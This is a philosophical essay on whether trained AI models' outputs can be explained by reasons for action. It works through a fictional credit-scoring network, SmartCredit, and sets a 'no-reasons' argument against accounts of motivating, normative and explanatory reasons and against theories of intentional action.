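# Whether a Trained Model's Outputs Can Be Explained by Reasons for Action

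## What the question asks, and the argument for answering no

A reason explanation accounts for an action by citing the considerations that the agent took to favour it and acted on. Philosophers call these motivating reasons. If a loan officer rejects an applicant for already owing too much, the debt is the officer's motivating reason, even if the officer has misread the file and there is no debt. Most everyday explanations of conduct take this form. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), a paper on explaining the behaviour of software agents, cites work by the psychologist Bertram Malle in which about three in four explanations of intentional behaviour were reason explanations. Banks, employers and courts now leave some decisions to trained models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on parameters adjusted on data rather than on hand-written rules. The people affected still ask for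 reasons, and it is unclear whether there are any to give.

Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) raises the problem with an invented case. Lucie applies to her bank for a mortgage and hands over her financial history and the passwords to her social media accounts. Within minutes the bank refuses her. A neural network named SmartCredit gave her a credit score of 550, which counts as very poor, and another part of the same system refused the loan because of that score. No human took a direct part in the decision. Lucie wants to know why the bank refused her.

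The bank begins by showing her the network, which is made of "neurons", small mathematical functions arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result to the next layer. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how much one neuron's output contributes to another's input. SmartCredit has ten layers of 128 neurons, which makes about 150,000 connections. Lucie's case enters as a list of about 100,000 integers, including the number of her Twitter followers and the number of times she has "liked" commercial posts on Facebook, and the network outputs 550. Lucie points to a neuron in the middle, whose output starts with 13,483, and asks what that number has to do with her creditworthiness. The bank replies that it has nothing in particular to do with it, because only the network as a whole yields an assessment. She then asks whether the result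 was due to her low income, the late credit card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film whom she follows. The bank can find each of these items in the input but cannot tell her how they affected the result. It has a complete record of the calculation, but the record contains millions of operations, none of which is recognisable as a point for or against giving her a loan.

The bank then tries to explain Lucie's score by describing how SmartCredit was trained. The programmers started with a database of millions of old cases, each scored by a human credit assessor. They repeatedly ran the cases through the network, measured how far its scores fell from the assessors' scores, and adjusted the weights slightly to reduce the error. This history explains why SmartCredit scores credit at all, since the same network trained on other data could have ended up sorting people by political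 affiliation. But the same history lies behind every score SmartCredit gives, so it cannot explain why Lucie's score differs from that of a neighbour who got 800. The assessors' reasons cannot explain her score either, because the assessors never saw her file, and the training adjusted the network to match their scores regardless of how it did so.

Part of the trouble is that someone who asks "why" may want several things at once. A refused borrower usually wants to know what to change before the next application, as Babic and Cohen (2023) note in *Algorithmic Explainability*. On Cappelen and Dever's account, Lucie also has a moral interest in being able to see that her treatment was not capricious. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, separate how a system produced an outcome from why the outcome is right, and hold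 that answering one question does not settle the other. What counts as a good answer also depends on who is asking. In an example from Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, engineers asking for an explanation of a car theft may want to hear about the forces on the car and how the glass broke, while a friend of the thief wants to hear what led him to do it.

A real bank could do a little better than the one in the story by entering Lucie's file again with a higher income and seeing whether the score rises. If it does, the bank has a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what change in the input would have changed the output, and Lucie has something to work on. Taylor treats such difference-making factors as at least a partial explanation of an event, though she doubts that people can always extract them from opaque systems. But even if income made the difference,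 that would not settle whether it was a reason *for which* SmartCredit gave the score. In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, the philosopher Sandis gives the example of someone who misses a lecture because he overslept. His oversleeping explains his absence, but it was not his reason for staying away. If he went to his doctor because he kept oversleeping, it would be his reason for going. Lucie's income might likewise explain her score without being a reason for which SmartCredit gave it.

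SmartCredit is fictional, but lenders have reason to want something like it. Stanford's business school reports research in which complex models predicted default more accurately than simpler ones and, to researcher Blattner's surprise, were also more equal across demographic groups. Blattner adds that a loan officer, doctor or judge given a model's recommendation still wants to know why the model made it, to decide how far to follow it.

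### Three kinds of trained model

SmartCredit is a supervised classifier. Developers train such a model by giving it examples with the right answers, or what they take to be the right answers, and adjusting its parameters until its outputs match. (Strictly, a model that outputs a number rather than a category does regression, but the difference doesn't affect the argument here.) After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the program uses them to calculate a score or label for each new case. Programs that sort spam, flag skin lesions as possibly cancerous or rank job applicants often work this way.

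A reinforcement learner acts in some environment, such as a game, and instead of a list of right answers it receives a reward, a number that reflects how well things went. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely in similar situations. AlphaZero, Google's program for chess, Go and shogi, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, with the result of each game as the reward. Training produces a policy, a mapping from situations to actions, and the actions can form long sequences that lead to a win many moves later. These sequences make it much more tempting to speak of reasons than in SmartCredit's case. People say that AlphaZero gave up a bishop *in order to* open a file, and Cappelen and Dever ask whether it makes its moves for reasons that humans could understand.

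Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. They then train it further by reward. People or other programs grade its answers, and the training makes answers like those with high grades more likely. The finished model produces text one token at a time. If a user asks it why it recommended one candidate over another, it will produce a fluent reply in the form of a reason, which SmartCredit could never do. But the reply may not name what actually produced the recommendation.

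Large networks of all three kinds are opaque, and Taylor distinguishes two forms of opacity. Some systems are opaque only because their owners keep the procedure secret. Others are opaque even to their designers, because their behaviour emerges from the interaction of code with complex training data, and nobody ever wrote the procedure down in terms a person could follow. Publishing everything would remove only the first form, since Lucie has already seen all the weights and the model is still opaque to her. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, trace the second form to the models' architecture and large number of dimensions. They favour replacing an opaque model with a simple one where possible, but for text, images or health records, a simple model that performs as well may be hard to find or may not exist.

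The claim that nobody can follow how a model works is independent of the claim that the model has no reasons. Cappelen and Dever point out that people have long explained and justified their actions without knowing anything about the neural networks in their heads, so a system can have reasons even if its workings are opaque. Transparency doesn't guarantee reasons either. Suppose a clerk can work out a credit score from a printed card that adds points for income and subtracts them for missed payments. Anyone can follow the calculation, but nobody thinks the card has motives. When Babic and colleagues write that the motivating reasons of complex models are "not accessible to us", they are objecting to a lack of access, and they note that their criticism does not depend on ascribing beliefs or desires to machines. The argument that follows makes the stronger claim that the models have no such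 reasons.

### The no-reasons argument

1. To explain a trained model's output by reasons for action is to cite the considerations for which the model produced it.
2. Only an intentional agent does anything for a consideration.
3. Trained models are not intentional agents.

Therefore the outputs of trained models have no explanation by reasons for action.

Sandis asks whether robots can act in the light of considerations that they take to favour what they do. Premise 1 applies this question to models. A fact that merely helped cause the output would not be enough.

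Premise 2 depends on what it is to take something to favour an action. An intentional attitude is a mental state that is about something, such as a belief, a desire or an intention, and an intentional agent is something that acts because of its own intentional attitudes. The loan officer can act on the applicant's debt because she believes that the debt exists and wants the bank to get its money back. Without this belief and desire, it is hard to see how she could treat the debt as a point against the loan. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on assessing agency in AI systems, takes a similar view. It treats agency as the capacity for intentional action and holds that beliefs and desires explain an action because they cause it.

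The usual support for premise 3 is that a description of a trained model mentions parameters and arithmetic but no beliefs or desires. Cappelen and Dever, who are otherwise generous to machines, remark in passing that AI systems presumably lack mental states. By contrast, programmers of older belief-desire-intention agents wrote "beliefs", "desires" and "intentions" into the program as explicit items, so it is straightforward to tell whether such an agent acted with a given intention, according to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems. Machine-learned models contain no such items, but this is weaker support than it may seem, because brains contain no items labelled "intention" either.

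The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Suppose that SmartCredit's score of 550 had an explanation by reasons for action. By premise 1, SmartCredit produced the score for some consideration. By premise 2, SmartCredit would then be an intentional agent, which contradicts premise 3. The same reasoning applies to any output of any trained model, provided that "reason" means a motivating reason throughout.

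The conclusion still allows causal explanations, such as the finding that a higher income would have raised Lucie's score. It also allows that the people who built SmartCredit and the bank that deployed it acted for reasons.

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, comes closest to this argument in print, though his reasoning is somewhat different. He asks whether either of the two main families of views about reason explanations could apply to the outputs of explanation methods, rather than relying on a general verdict about agency. On the view that motivating reasons are causes or dispositions, he finds it unclear how the states of a black-box model could amount to treating something as counting in favour of a classification. On the rival view, a reason explanation shows the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective, which requires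 a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff concludes that causal explanation is the better model, and he warns that talk of reasons may lead users to expect too much of the system and rely on it too heavily. In legal writing, *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* discusses a related charge, that AI systems cannot adequately explain their decisions because they do not base the explanations on motivations.

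### Three ways out

One can reject premise 1 and say that motivating reasons are the wrong kind to look for. Philosophers also speak of normative reasons, which are facts that count for or against an action whether or not anyone notices them, and of explanatory reasons, which are any facts that explain why something happened. Babic and colleagues appeal to normative reasons. They hold that the subject of an automated decision is owed a justification, which needs no motives. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, describe the workings of a network in terms of reasons without first establishing that the network is an agent. A third possibility is to look for motives in the people behind the system. Kolarova and Schmude cite findings that people see such systems as "hand puppets" of the institutions that use them, and Lucie could naturally take the refusal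 as the bank's act, with the bank's reasons behind it. All of these proposals may give her something worth having, but they change what she is asking for and are compatible with the claim that SmartCredit itself had no motivating reason.

Premise 2 fails if a system can have a motivating reason without a full set of beliefs and desires. The best-known way to weaken the requirement is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a thing's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. Cappelen and Dever hint at another. They build their theory of meaning by taking accounts designed for humans and removing what is peculiar to humans, and they suggest that a theory of reasons for AI systems might be built the same way, though they do not develop one. The difficulty for any such proposal is to weaken the requirement enough to include some trained models without also including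 the clerk's printed card.

The remaining option is to deny premise 3 and claim that some trained models are intentional agents. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) formally define intention in terms of the reasons for which an agent chooses its decision, and use this definition to infer the intentions of reinforcement learners and language models from their behaviour. They concede that ascribing intent to AI systems is contentious and that no universally accepted theory of intention covers them. *Towards Responsible AI* also holds that learned agents plan implicitly, and looks for evidence of intentional behaviour towards a goal in an agent's policy, but cautions that an agent acting at random might produce the same behaviour by chance. Premise 3 is therefore in dispute, and assuming it would beg the question. It needs to be tested separately for each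 kind of model, because it could well be true of a credit scorer and false of a system that pursues a goal over many steps.

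## Reasons that justify, reasons that motivate and reasons that explain

The no-reasons argument is only about motivating reasons, but the word "reason" can also refer to a fact that explains a model's output or a fact that counts in favour of it. If the bank tells Lucie that her late payments are the reason SmartCredit scored her low, its statement can be read in several ways, some much easier to defend than others.

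Normative reasons, the facts for and against an action, can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke that is funny but will embarrass someone. Its being funny is a reason to tell it, the embarrassment is a reason not to, and whether one ought to tell it depends on how the two weigh against each other. Philosophers call such reasons *pro tanto*, meaning that they carry some weight but can be outweighed. Some philosophers doubt that facts nobody has noticed can be normative reasons, because of cases like one of Judith Thomson's. In her case, flipping a light switch at home will badly burn a neighbour through a coincidence no one could foresee. These philosophers find it hard to accept that one ought not to flip the switch, and some of them count only facts that the agent knows or could know.

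A motivating reason may also be a normative one, but it need not be. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks. If she does so because the tax will reduce child obesity, that fact is both a normative reason for the tax and her motivating reason. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The effect on obesity would still be a normative reason for the tax, but it would not be her motivating reason.

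Usage of "explanatory reason" varies. Some authors reserve the term for an agent's own reasons when these explain what she did, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Reasons for Action* mentions a much broader use, which covers anything that explains anything. Alvarez (2009), in *How many kinds of reasons?*, argues against treating "motivating" and "explanatory" as synonyms. Fred's generosity may explain why he gives to charity, but he doesn't think his generosity is what makes giving right.

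In another of her examples, John punches Peter because Peter has betrayed him. John's motivating reason is that Peter betrayed him, since he thinks the betrayal calls for the punch. But he would not have been moved by a betrayal he didn't know about, so the fact that he knows about it can also explain the punch. This fact is about John's state of mind, and he doesn't treat it as a reason in favour of punching Peter. In *Reasons for action, acting for reasons, and rationality*, Alvarez (2016) gives the example of Ada, who goes into college on a Saturday for an important lecture. The fact that there is a lecture favours her going and is also her reason for going, while the fact that she knows about it explains why she goes.

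The differences between these kinds of reason are clearer when the agent is mistaken. In a well-known example from Bernard Williams, a man who wants a gin and tonic mistakes petrol for gin, mixes it with tonic and drinks it. He had no normative reason to drink it, and good reason not to. His motivating reason was that it was gin. That can't explain why he drank it, because a falsehood can't explain anything. The explanatory reason is that he believed it was gin.

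These are different roles, but Alvarez thinks any fact can in principle play any of them. A nurse tells Jess to fast because she is having an operation the next day, and Jess later mentions the operation to a friend to explain why she is turning down dinner. The nurse uses the fact to justify fasting, and Jess uses the same fact to explain her fasting. Alvarez also rejects the idea that natural events have causes but not reasons. If a rise in pressure caused an explosion, then the fact that the pressure rose is the reason why the explosion occurred, but it is not *the explosion's* reason for occurring.

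### Mental states or facts

Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a motivating reason is. For much of the twentieth century, most took it to be a mental state. Donald Davidson identified an agent's reason with a belief paired with a desire or some similar attitude, and Michael Smith later defended a similar view. On this view, the drinker's reason is his belief that the bottle contains gin, together with his desire for a gin and tonic. The view is appealing because nobody can act on a consideration that has never occurred to them, and because people who act for reasons usually want something.

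The main objection to the view that motivating reasons are mental states comes from how people deliberate. Alvarez discusses Othello, who kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. When he learns of Iago's deceit, he despairs because she was not unfaithful, and he had taken her infidelity to demand the killing. It is still true that he believed she was unfaithful, so his belief can hardly be the consideration he acted on. Jonathan Dancy adds a "normative constraint" that a motivating reason must be the sort of thing that could also be a good reason, since people sometimes act for good reasons. Good reasons are facts, and mental states are not. One can reply that the reason is the fact *that* the agent has the belief, but such facts seldom figure in deliberation. An exception is a man who goes to his doctor because he is convinced that the Security Services are pursuing him.

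If reasons are facts, it is hard to say what someone's reason is when they act on a false belief. Dancy allows the false consideration itself to be the agent's reason. Alvarez doesn't, because it sounds paradoxical to say that Ellie's reason for pushing you is that you are stepping on her toes, although you aren't. She holds that Ellie acts on an *apparent* reason, which isn't a bad reason, just as a forged Chagall isn't a bad Chagall. Who is right makes little difference to the no-reasons argument, since a consideration can be an apparent reason only if some agent treats it as a reason.

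Freitag (2024), in *Reasons and 'because'*, defends the older view by looking at how people change their plans. Asked why she is going to London, Mary says "because John is there". Dancy and Alvarez would conclude that her reason is John's being in London, since she is thinking about John and not about her own beliefs. Freitag compares this with a case in which Mary has been to a lecture on neurophysiology and says that she is going to London because her "XYZ-neurons" have fired. If she learns that those neurons did not fire, she keeps her plan and looks for another explanation of it. In the first case, however, she gives up the trip if she learns that her friend mistook someone else for John on Piccadilly, and even moderate doubt about where John is makes her less willing to go to any trouble for it. Freitag infers that Mary, in giving her reason, expresses an intention and a belief and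 presents the intention as based on the belief, rather than reporting that one fact explains another. Freitag therefore concludes that her reason is the belief.

The comparison shows a difference between giving a reason and offering a theory about oneself, but it is less clear whether it shows that the reason is a mental state. Those who take reasons to be facts already accept that John's being in London can move Mary only if she believes he is there, and Dancy suggests that her belief merely enables the explanation. To show that the reason is a mental state, Freitag assumes that the reason someone gives is whatever "because" connects to the intention, which his opponents need not accept.

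Part of the dispute is also verbal. In a passage that Alvarez quotes, Stephen Darwall points out that Dancy uses "motivating reason" for what Smith calls "the agent's normative reason", while Smith uses it for the belief and desire that explain the behaviour. So if an engineer claimed to have found a model's motivating reasons, she would mean states of the model if she were using the term in Smith's sense, and something the model took into account if she were using it in Dancy's.

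### What each view would ask of a machine

If motivating reasons are mental states, then SmartCredit has one only if some of its internal states are beliefs and, on Davidson's version, others are desires or something like them. Between the input and the score of 550, it would need a state that amounts to believing that Lucie paid late, and perhaps another that amounts to wanting the bank to avoid bad debts. The score would also have to result from these states. We would have to examine the network to find out whether they exist, because a description of Lucie's file could not show this.

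If reasons are facts, nobody has to find the reason inside the network, because Lucie's late payments are out in the world. A list of the items in her file that lowered the score also has the right form, since a loan officer would give a similar list if asked for reasons. But Alvarez thinks it undeniable that nobody can act for a reason without believing, knowing or otherwise accepting the consideration in question. Some philosophers require knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with someone who leaves for an appointment after seeing that a clock reads five. The clock has stopped, but it happens to be five. The person's belief was true and justified, but on this stricter view the person was lucky and was not guided by the fact that it was five. By that standard, SmartCredit would have to know that Lucie paid late in order to act for that reason.

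Neither view makes it easier for the machine to count as acting for a reason, because both require belief. On one view the reason is itself a belief, and on the other an agent must have a belief to act for a reason. Premise 2 of the no-reasons argument is compatible with both.

Freitag's test distinguishes two ways Mary might be using the word "because". It assumes that she has beliefs and intentions, and someone applying it to SmartCredit would have to show that SmartCredit has them too. If the score goes up when the bank deletes the late payments from the file, this resembles Mary unpacking when she stops believing that John is in London. But the clerk's printed card would also give a higher total without a missed payment, and the card has no beliefs.

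### Whether "reason" has one meaning

Some philosophers deny that "reason" has several meanings. *Explaining Reasons* (Finlay 2012) holds that it always means an explanation of why something is so. The reason the traffic light isn't turning green is that the car didn't cross the sensor, which explains the delay to anyone who knows roughly how traffic signals work. A normative reason explains why an action would be good for some end, meaning that the action makes the end more likely. Plaque decays teeth, and this is a reason to brush them because it explains why brushing makes you more likely to stay healthy. On this account, motivating reasons are the normative reasons, real or supposed, for which agents act.

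If every reason is an explanation, then SmartCredit's output has a reason, since something explains it, but that does not give SmartCredit a reason of its own. Finlay observes that we can say something is "good for the car" but not that it is "a reason for the car", and he takes this to suggest that having a reason requires some cognitive powers. On his account, having a reason means having an explanation, which only a subject with some background information can have.

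He also holds that a reason can favour a thing's doing something even when someone else has the reason. The brutality of war is a reason for hostilities to cease, but statesmen have that reason, not the hostilities. Similarly, Lucie's late payments could be a reason for the bank, in favour of SmartCredit's giving her a low score, without being a reason that SmartCredit has. A normative reason can therefore bear on what a model does even if the model is no more an agent than the hostilities are.

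Logins, in *Normative Reasons*, defends an "erotetic" (question-based) view, on which normative reasons are appropriate answers to normative "why" questions, such as "Why should I do this?" But he thinks people can use a "why" question to request either an explanation or an argument. In a later reply, Finlay sets out Logins's example, "Why are dolphins not fish?" Someone who already accepts that they aren't fish may want an explanation from evolution. Someone who doubts it wants an argument, and Logins thinks "because biologists have shown it" would be an appropriate answer, although it doesn't explain why dolphins are not fish.

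Lucie could ask "Why am I a bad risk?" to get either an explanation or evidence. If she accepts that she is a bad risk, she wants to hear about her debts or her income. If she doubts it, the bank might answer that SmartCredit gave her a score of 550 and that people with such scores often default. This is an argument of a sort that she is a bad risk, but it doesn't explain what makes her one.

Finlay thinks "why" questions are often short for longer ones, and he sees no need for two kinds of "why". "Why jump in the pond?" can mean "Why should I jump in the pond?", but a parent who says it to a muddy toddler may mean "Why did you jump in the pond?" Likewise, the remark about biologists answers the question why the speaker *says* that dolphins aren't fish. On this reading, the score of 550 explains why the bank *thinks* Lucie is a bad risk. That is a good explanation, but she may have asked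 about something else. Finlay's proposal is simpler, but on either account someone has to spell out Lucie's question in full before anyone can tell whether the bank has answered it.

Fogal, in *Deflationary Pluralism about Motivating Reasons*, is more sceptical about how much ordinary talk can settle. People call all sorts of things reasons because all sorts of things can answer a "why" question. Rachel's reason for going into law might be described as "that it pays well" or "to make money". If law doesn't pay well, the first can't be her reason, at least on the standard view of such sentences, but the second can, even if she leaves the profession before her first pay cheque. Fogal argues that what people cite merely represents a larger body of information, which is what really explains the action. He suspects that asking what kind of thing a reason is may be like asking what kind of thing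 a way or an amount is, and he thinks those who identify reasons with facts, propositions or mental states are each partly right. If Fogal is right, we can't tell whether a model has motivating reasons by checking whether it sounds natural to say so.

### The late payments again

Fogal does offer a convenient way to keep the readings apart, which is to give each its own form of words. The bank's sentence could mean any of the following:

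- Her late payments are the reason *why* SmartCredit scored her low.
- Her late payments are a reason *for the bank to* give her a low score.
- *SmartCredit's reason for* scoring her low is that she paid late.

Suppose the bank has run her file again with a clean payment record and the score has risen well above 550. Then it is plainly true that SmartCredit scored her low because of her payment record. This is only part of the explanation, since the payments lowered her score in combination with the rest of the file and the network's parameters, but everyday explanations are also partial. For example, when Alvarez says that her tulips died because the spring was unusually cold, she leaves out that she failed to bring them in.

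The bank has to be careful even here, because the late payments might really be another customer's, entered in Lucie's file by mistake. In that case she never paid late, so her late payments cannot be the reason for anything. She got her score because her file *recorded* late payments. This resembles the case of the drinker, whose behaviour one can explain only by what he believed. But the resemblance does not show that SmartCredit "believed" she had paid late, since a file can contain a false entry without anyone believing it. The disagreement between the two sides is about whether the network's use of the entry amounts to belief.

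The claim about a reason for the bank may also be true. Missed payments plausibly have some bearing on whether a borrower will repay, though Lucie missed hers in her early twenties, and other facts may outweigh them. Lucie also follows fans of French film on Twitter. If removing this fact from her file raised her score, it would explain the score just as well as the missed payments did, but most people would deny that it counts against lending her money. On Finlay's account, whether it does depends on the end in view. If following such people were associated with a higher rate of default, it might be a reason to refuse her relative to the end of avoiding losses, but not relative to the end of judging applicants by how they have handled credit. The bank can't learn from the experiment with the file which of these ends it should have.

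The contested claim is that SmartCredit had a reason of its own, meaning that it took the late payments to count in favour of a low score and gave the score on that account. Rerunning the file cannot establish this. Alvarez quotes Jennifer Hornsby's remark that a structural flaw was the reason why a bridge collapsed, but the bridge had no reason to collapse. An engineer could confirm the flaw's role by strengthening a model of the bridge and finding that it stands, but the bridge would still have had no reason to collapse.

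People oversimplify the question of whether models have reasons when they establish one of these claims and then assert another. An enthusiast shows that the late payments made the difference, calls them "the reason", and then talks about what SmartCredit held against Lucie. A bank may also blur explanation and justification when it tells her "the reason" for the refusal. She takes the refusal to be reasonable, when she has learned only which entry lowered her score. Sceptics make the opposite mistake if they argue that SmartCredit has no motives and conclude that there is no reason for Lucie's score. A simple experiment could show that there is one, and denying it may leave her thinking that there is nothing to find out.

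Such slides are hard to avoid because we ask about decisions in words that come from dealing with people. In Cappelen and Dever's story, Lucie wants to know how the score resulted from "other meaningful considerations that SmartCredit is taking into account", and what in her history SmartCredit found objectionable. Taken literally, both questions presuppose that SmartCredit has motivating reasons, but she might be satisfied with an answer that only mentioned what made the difference to the score.

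Cappelen and Dever also ask, briefly, whether explanations of AI should follow the model of motivating reasons or explanatory reasons. On the explanatory model, an explanation must be a true account of what produced the output, and one can test it by changing the input or examining the network without deciding whether SmartCredit is an agent. On the motivating model, an explanation must identify what SmartCredit took to favour the score. That consideration could be false, as the drinker's reason was, provided that SmartCredit accepted it and acted on it. Experiments on Lucie's file cannot supply such an explanation until it is clear what it would mean for a network to accept a consideration and act on it.

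## What it takes to act for a reason

According to Premise 2 of the no-reasons argument, only intentional agents can act for a consideration. Philosophers of action disagree about what must be true of a loan officer for an applicant's debts to be her reason for refusing him a loan, and a model might meet the requirements of one account but not another.

### A question the agent can answer

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Most of the difficulty is in specifying that sense. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" answers a "why" question, but it gives the cause of a mishap rather than a reason for it. Someone who answers "I did not know I was doing that" rejects the question. Suppose a loan officer's stamp shakes the next desk each time she refuses an application. If someone asks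 why she is shaking the desk, she can say that she didn't know she was, but she could hardly say this about the refusals. Her action is therefore intentional under the description "refusing an application" but not under the description "shaking the desk".

People also know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. Anscombe illustrates how odd this knowledge is with a man who has a shopping list and a detective who follows him, writing down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match what the man buys, the mistake is in the list, but if the man's own list doesn't match, the mistake is in what he bought. An agent's knowledge of what she is doing is like the man's list, because her conduct can fall short of it.

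Anscombe argues that intention shows in the order of an agent's answers to the question "Why?", and she denies that calling an action intentional mentions some extra feature that accompanies it. In her main example, a man pumps poisoned water into the supply of a house. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* describes it, he is moving his arm because he is pumping water, and he is pumping because he is replenishing the supply. He might add that he wants to poison the people inside. If he says instead that he knew about the poison but was only doing his job, the poisoning is no longer part of this order, though Anscombe asks whether a man can settle what he intends just by saying so. Someone who answers "for no particular reason" still accepts the question, but she thinks there would be no such thing as intentional action if nobody ever gave any other answer.

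To meet this account, a system would have to want something, take steps towards it, and know which steps it was taking without having to find out. The desire would not need to be a separate component. A complete log of SmartCredit's calculations would not help, because it would only record what the system did, like a detective's list of what a shopper buys.

### A belief and a desire that cause the action

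In 1963, Donald Davidson attacked the view, then held by many philosophers, that explaining an action by a reason is independent of explaining it by a cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these philosophers thought that causal explanation relied on laws, whereas a reason showed how the action fitted into a larger pattern of rational behaviour. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, divides Davidson's argument into two main claims: that a "primary reason" always consists of a belief and a pro-attitude related in the right way, and that primary reasons are causes. A pro-attitude is any state of being in favour of something, from an urge to a sense of duty. For example, someone who flips a switch may want to light the room and believe that flipping the switch will do it. The desire and belief rationalise the action, meaning that they show what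 the agent saw in it, and on Davidson's account they also cause it.

Davidson argues for adding the cause by pointing out that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason. Suppose the loan officer knows that an applicant has heavy debts and also recognises him as a neighbour who once insulted her. She wants to protect the bank, and she would enjoy revenge. Either motive would make sense of a refusal, but she may have refused him only out of revenge. Davidson asks what the difference could be, if not which motive caused the refusal. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, agrees that Davidson's opponents had no good answer. They could say what counted in favour of an action from the agent's point of view, but this doesn't explain why the agent acted.

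Davidson later found a difficulty for his own account. Suppose a climber is holding another man on a rope. The climber believes that loosening his hold would make him safer, and he wants to be safer. This belief and desire so unnerve him that his grip loosens. They rationalise letting go and cause it, but he didn't let go intentionally, and being safer was not his reason. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson suggested that the attitudes must cause the action in the right way, perhaps through a course of practical reasoning, but he despaired of spelling out what that way is. In a later essay that Hieronymi quotes, he doubted that anyone could do it without using notions such as evidence or a good reason for believing, which go beyond the beliefs, desires and causes he started with.

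The same problem can arise in software. Suppose SmartCredit stores each debt in a field too small for large numbers, Lucie's debt overflows it, and the corrupted value happens to lower her score. A large debt is a reason for a low score, and here it caused one, but only by accident. So an engineer who finds that an input made the difference to an output has met only part of Davidson's challenge. On his account, a system would need a belief and a pro-attitude that made sense of its output and caused it in the right way.

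### A competence to do what reasons favour

Susanne Mantel tries to rule out the climber by appealing to abilities. Cunningham, in *Susanne Mantel's Determined by Reasons*, explains Mantel's account through the example of Cassidy, who has promised to meet a friend for lunch. If Cassidy goes only because she is hungry, she does what the promise favours but does not act in response to it. To do that, she must believe that she promised, be motivated to go, and then go. Each step must show a competence. An epistemic competence reliably produces beliefs that match the facts, a volitional competence produces motivations that match what those facts favour, and an executional competence produces actions that match the motivations. The account excludes the climber because his slackening grip shows no competence to do what he is motivated to do.

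Mantel explains what it is to act for a *normative* reason, but premise 2 covers more than that. Her account would have to be looser to include the man who drank petrol believing it was gin.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Determined by Reasons* asks whether someone could act for a certain kind of reason just once, with no standing disposition to do so again. It also doubts that dispositions explain much here, since it tells us little to say that people who act for good reasons are disposed to respond properly to them. Cunningham objects that Mantel lets a reliable sign of a belief trigger the competence in place of the belief itself. Suppose Cassidy represses her beliefs about her promises, but her analyst has told her that each repressed belief makes her right eye twitch. Her eye twitches, she finds a lunch date in her diary, works out that she must believe she promised, and goes. Mantel's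 account implies that Cassidy may be responding to the promise. Cunningham doubts this, because a reason that moves someone to act should be one she can use in her own reasoning, and Cassidy can't reason with a belief she has repressed.

A trained model does not meet Mantel's requirements just by reliably matching one thing to another, which is what training aims at. The competences have to connect a belief, a motivation and an action, and reliability alone does not turn an internal state into a belief. If Cunningham is right, the system must also be able to reason with what it believes.

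### A question the agent settles

Hieronymi thinks the climber example shows a problem beyond the faulty causal chain. The states that caused the climber's movement had the right contents, but he never *treated* his safety as a reason for letting go. On her account, someone who acts for reasons takes certain considerations to settle the question of whether to act, by doing so intends to act, and then carries out the intention. In her example, Erin leaves a room because she thinks the meeting is over. The explanation is that she took the end of the meeting to settle whether to leave. This remains true even if the meeting is still going on, because the explanation is about what Erin did with the consideration.

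Hieronymi says that the connections in this account are too tight to allow deviant chains, but she does not explain those connections. She compares her account to saying that a player won a match by scoring more points than her opponent. That answer is uninformative, but any better explanation of the win has to explain how the player scored those points. Likewise, a fuller theory might identify the mental states or neurological events that amount to taking a consideration to settle a question. She adds that taking a consideration this way means treating it as conclusive, not holding a belief about it.

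A case in Schmidt's *Where reasons and reasoning come apart* challenges attempts to understand reasons as premises of good reasoning. Peter wakes up hungover and finds himself intending to go to the florist's. He infers that it must be his wedding anniversary, on which he always gives his husband ten red roses, so he buys them. His intention to go to the florist's was a premise of good reasoning that ended in his giving the roses, but it doesn't count in favour of giving them. Hieronymi can perhaps reply that the intention bore on what day it was, not on whether to give the roses. Even so, the case is a warning against reading a system's reasons off the steps of its calculation, since a step can lead to an output without counting in favour of it.

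On Hieronymi's account, a machine acts for a reason only if it faces an open question about what to do and settles that question by treating something as decisive. SmartCredit's output settles a question for the bank, but it could do so even if SmartCredit itself faced no question.

### Taking one thing to support another

A credit score is more like a judgment than an action, so an account of inference may suit SmartCredit better than an account of action. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, sets practical reasoning aside and asks what it is to reason from some beliefs to another. In his example, he remembers that it rained last night and concludes, from this and his knowledge that rain makes the streets wet, that the streets are wet. If one belief merely caused another through some quirk of the brain, that would not be an inference. His Taking Condition says that a thinker who infers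 must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of this. If the condition is extended to action, the loan officer must take the debts to support a refusal and refuse because of this.

Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, argues that some psychological fact about a person must make something her reason for a judgment. In the fully explicit case, which he calls "reasoning 2.0", a thinker considers a proposition and asks what follows from it. It strikes her that a second proposition follows, and she checks whether this is plausible before judging it to be true. Few inferences take this much work, and Boghossian grants that the inference about the wet streets does not seem to contain a separate state of taking the premises to support the conclusion, although an adult could form the thought that they do. Young children also seem to infer,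 but it is less clear that they could form that thought.

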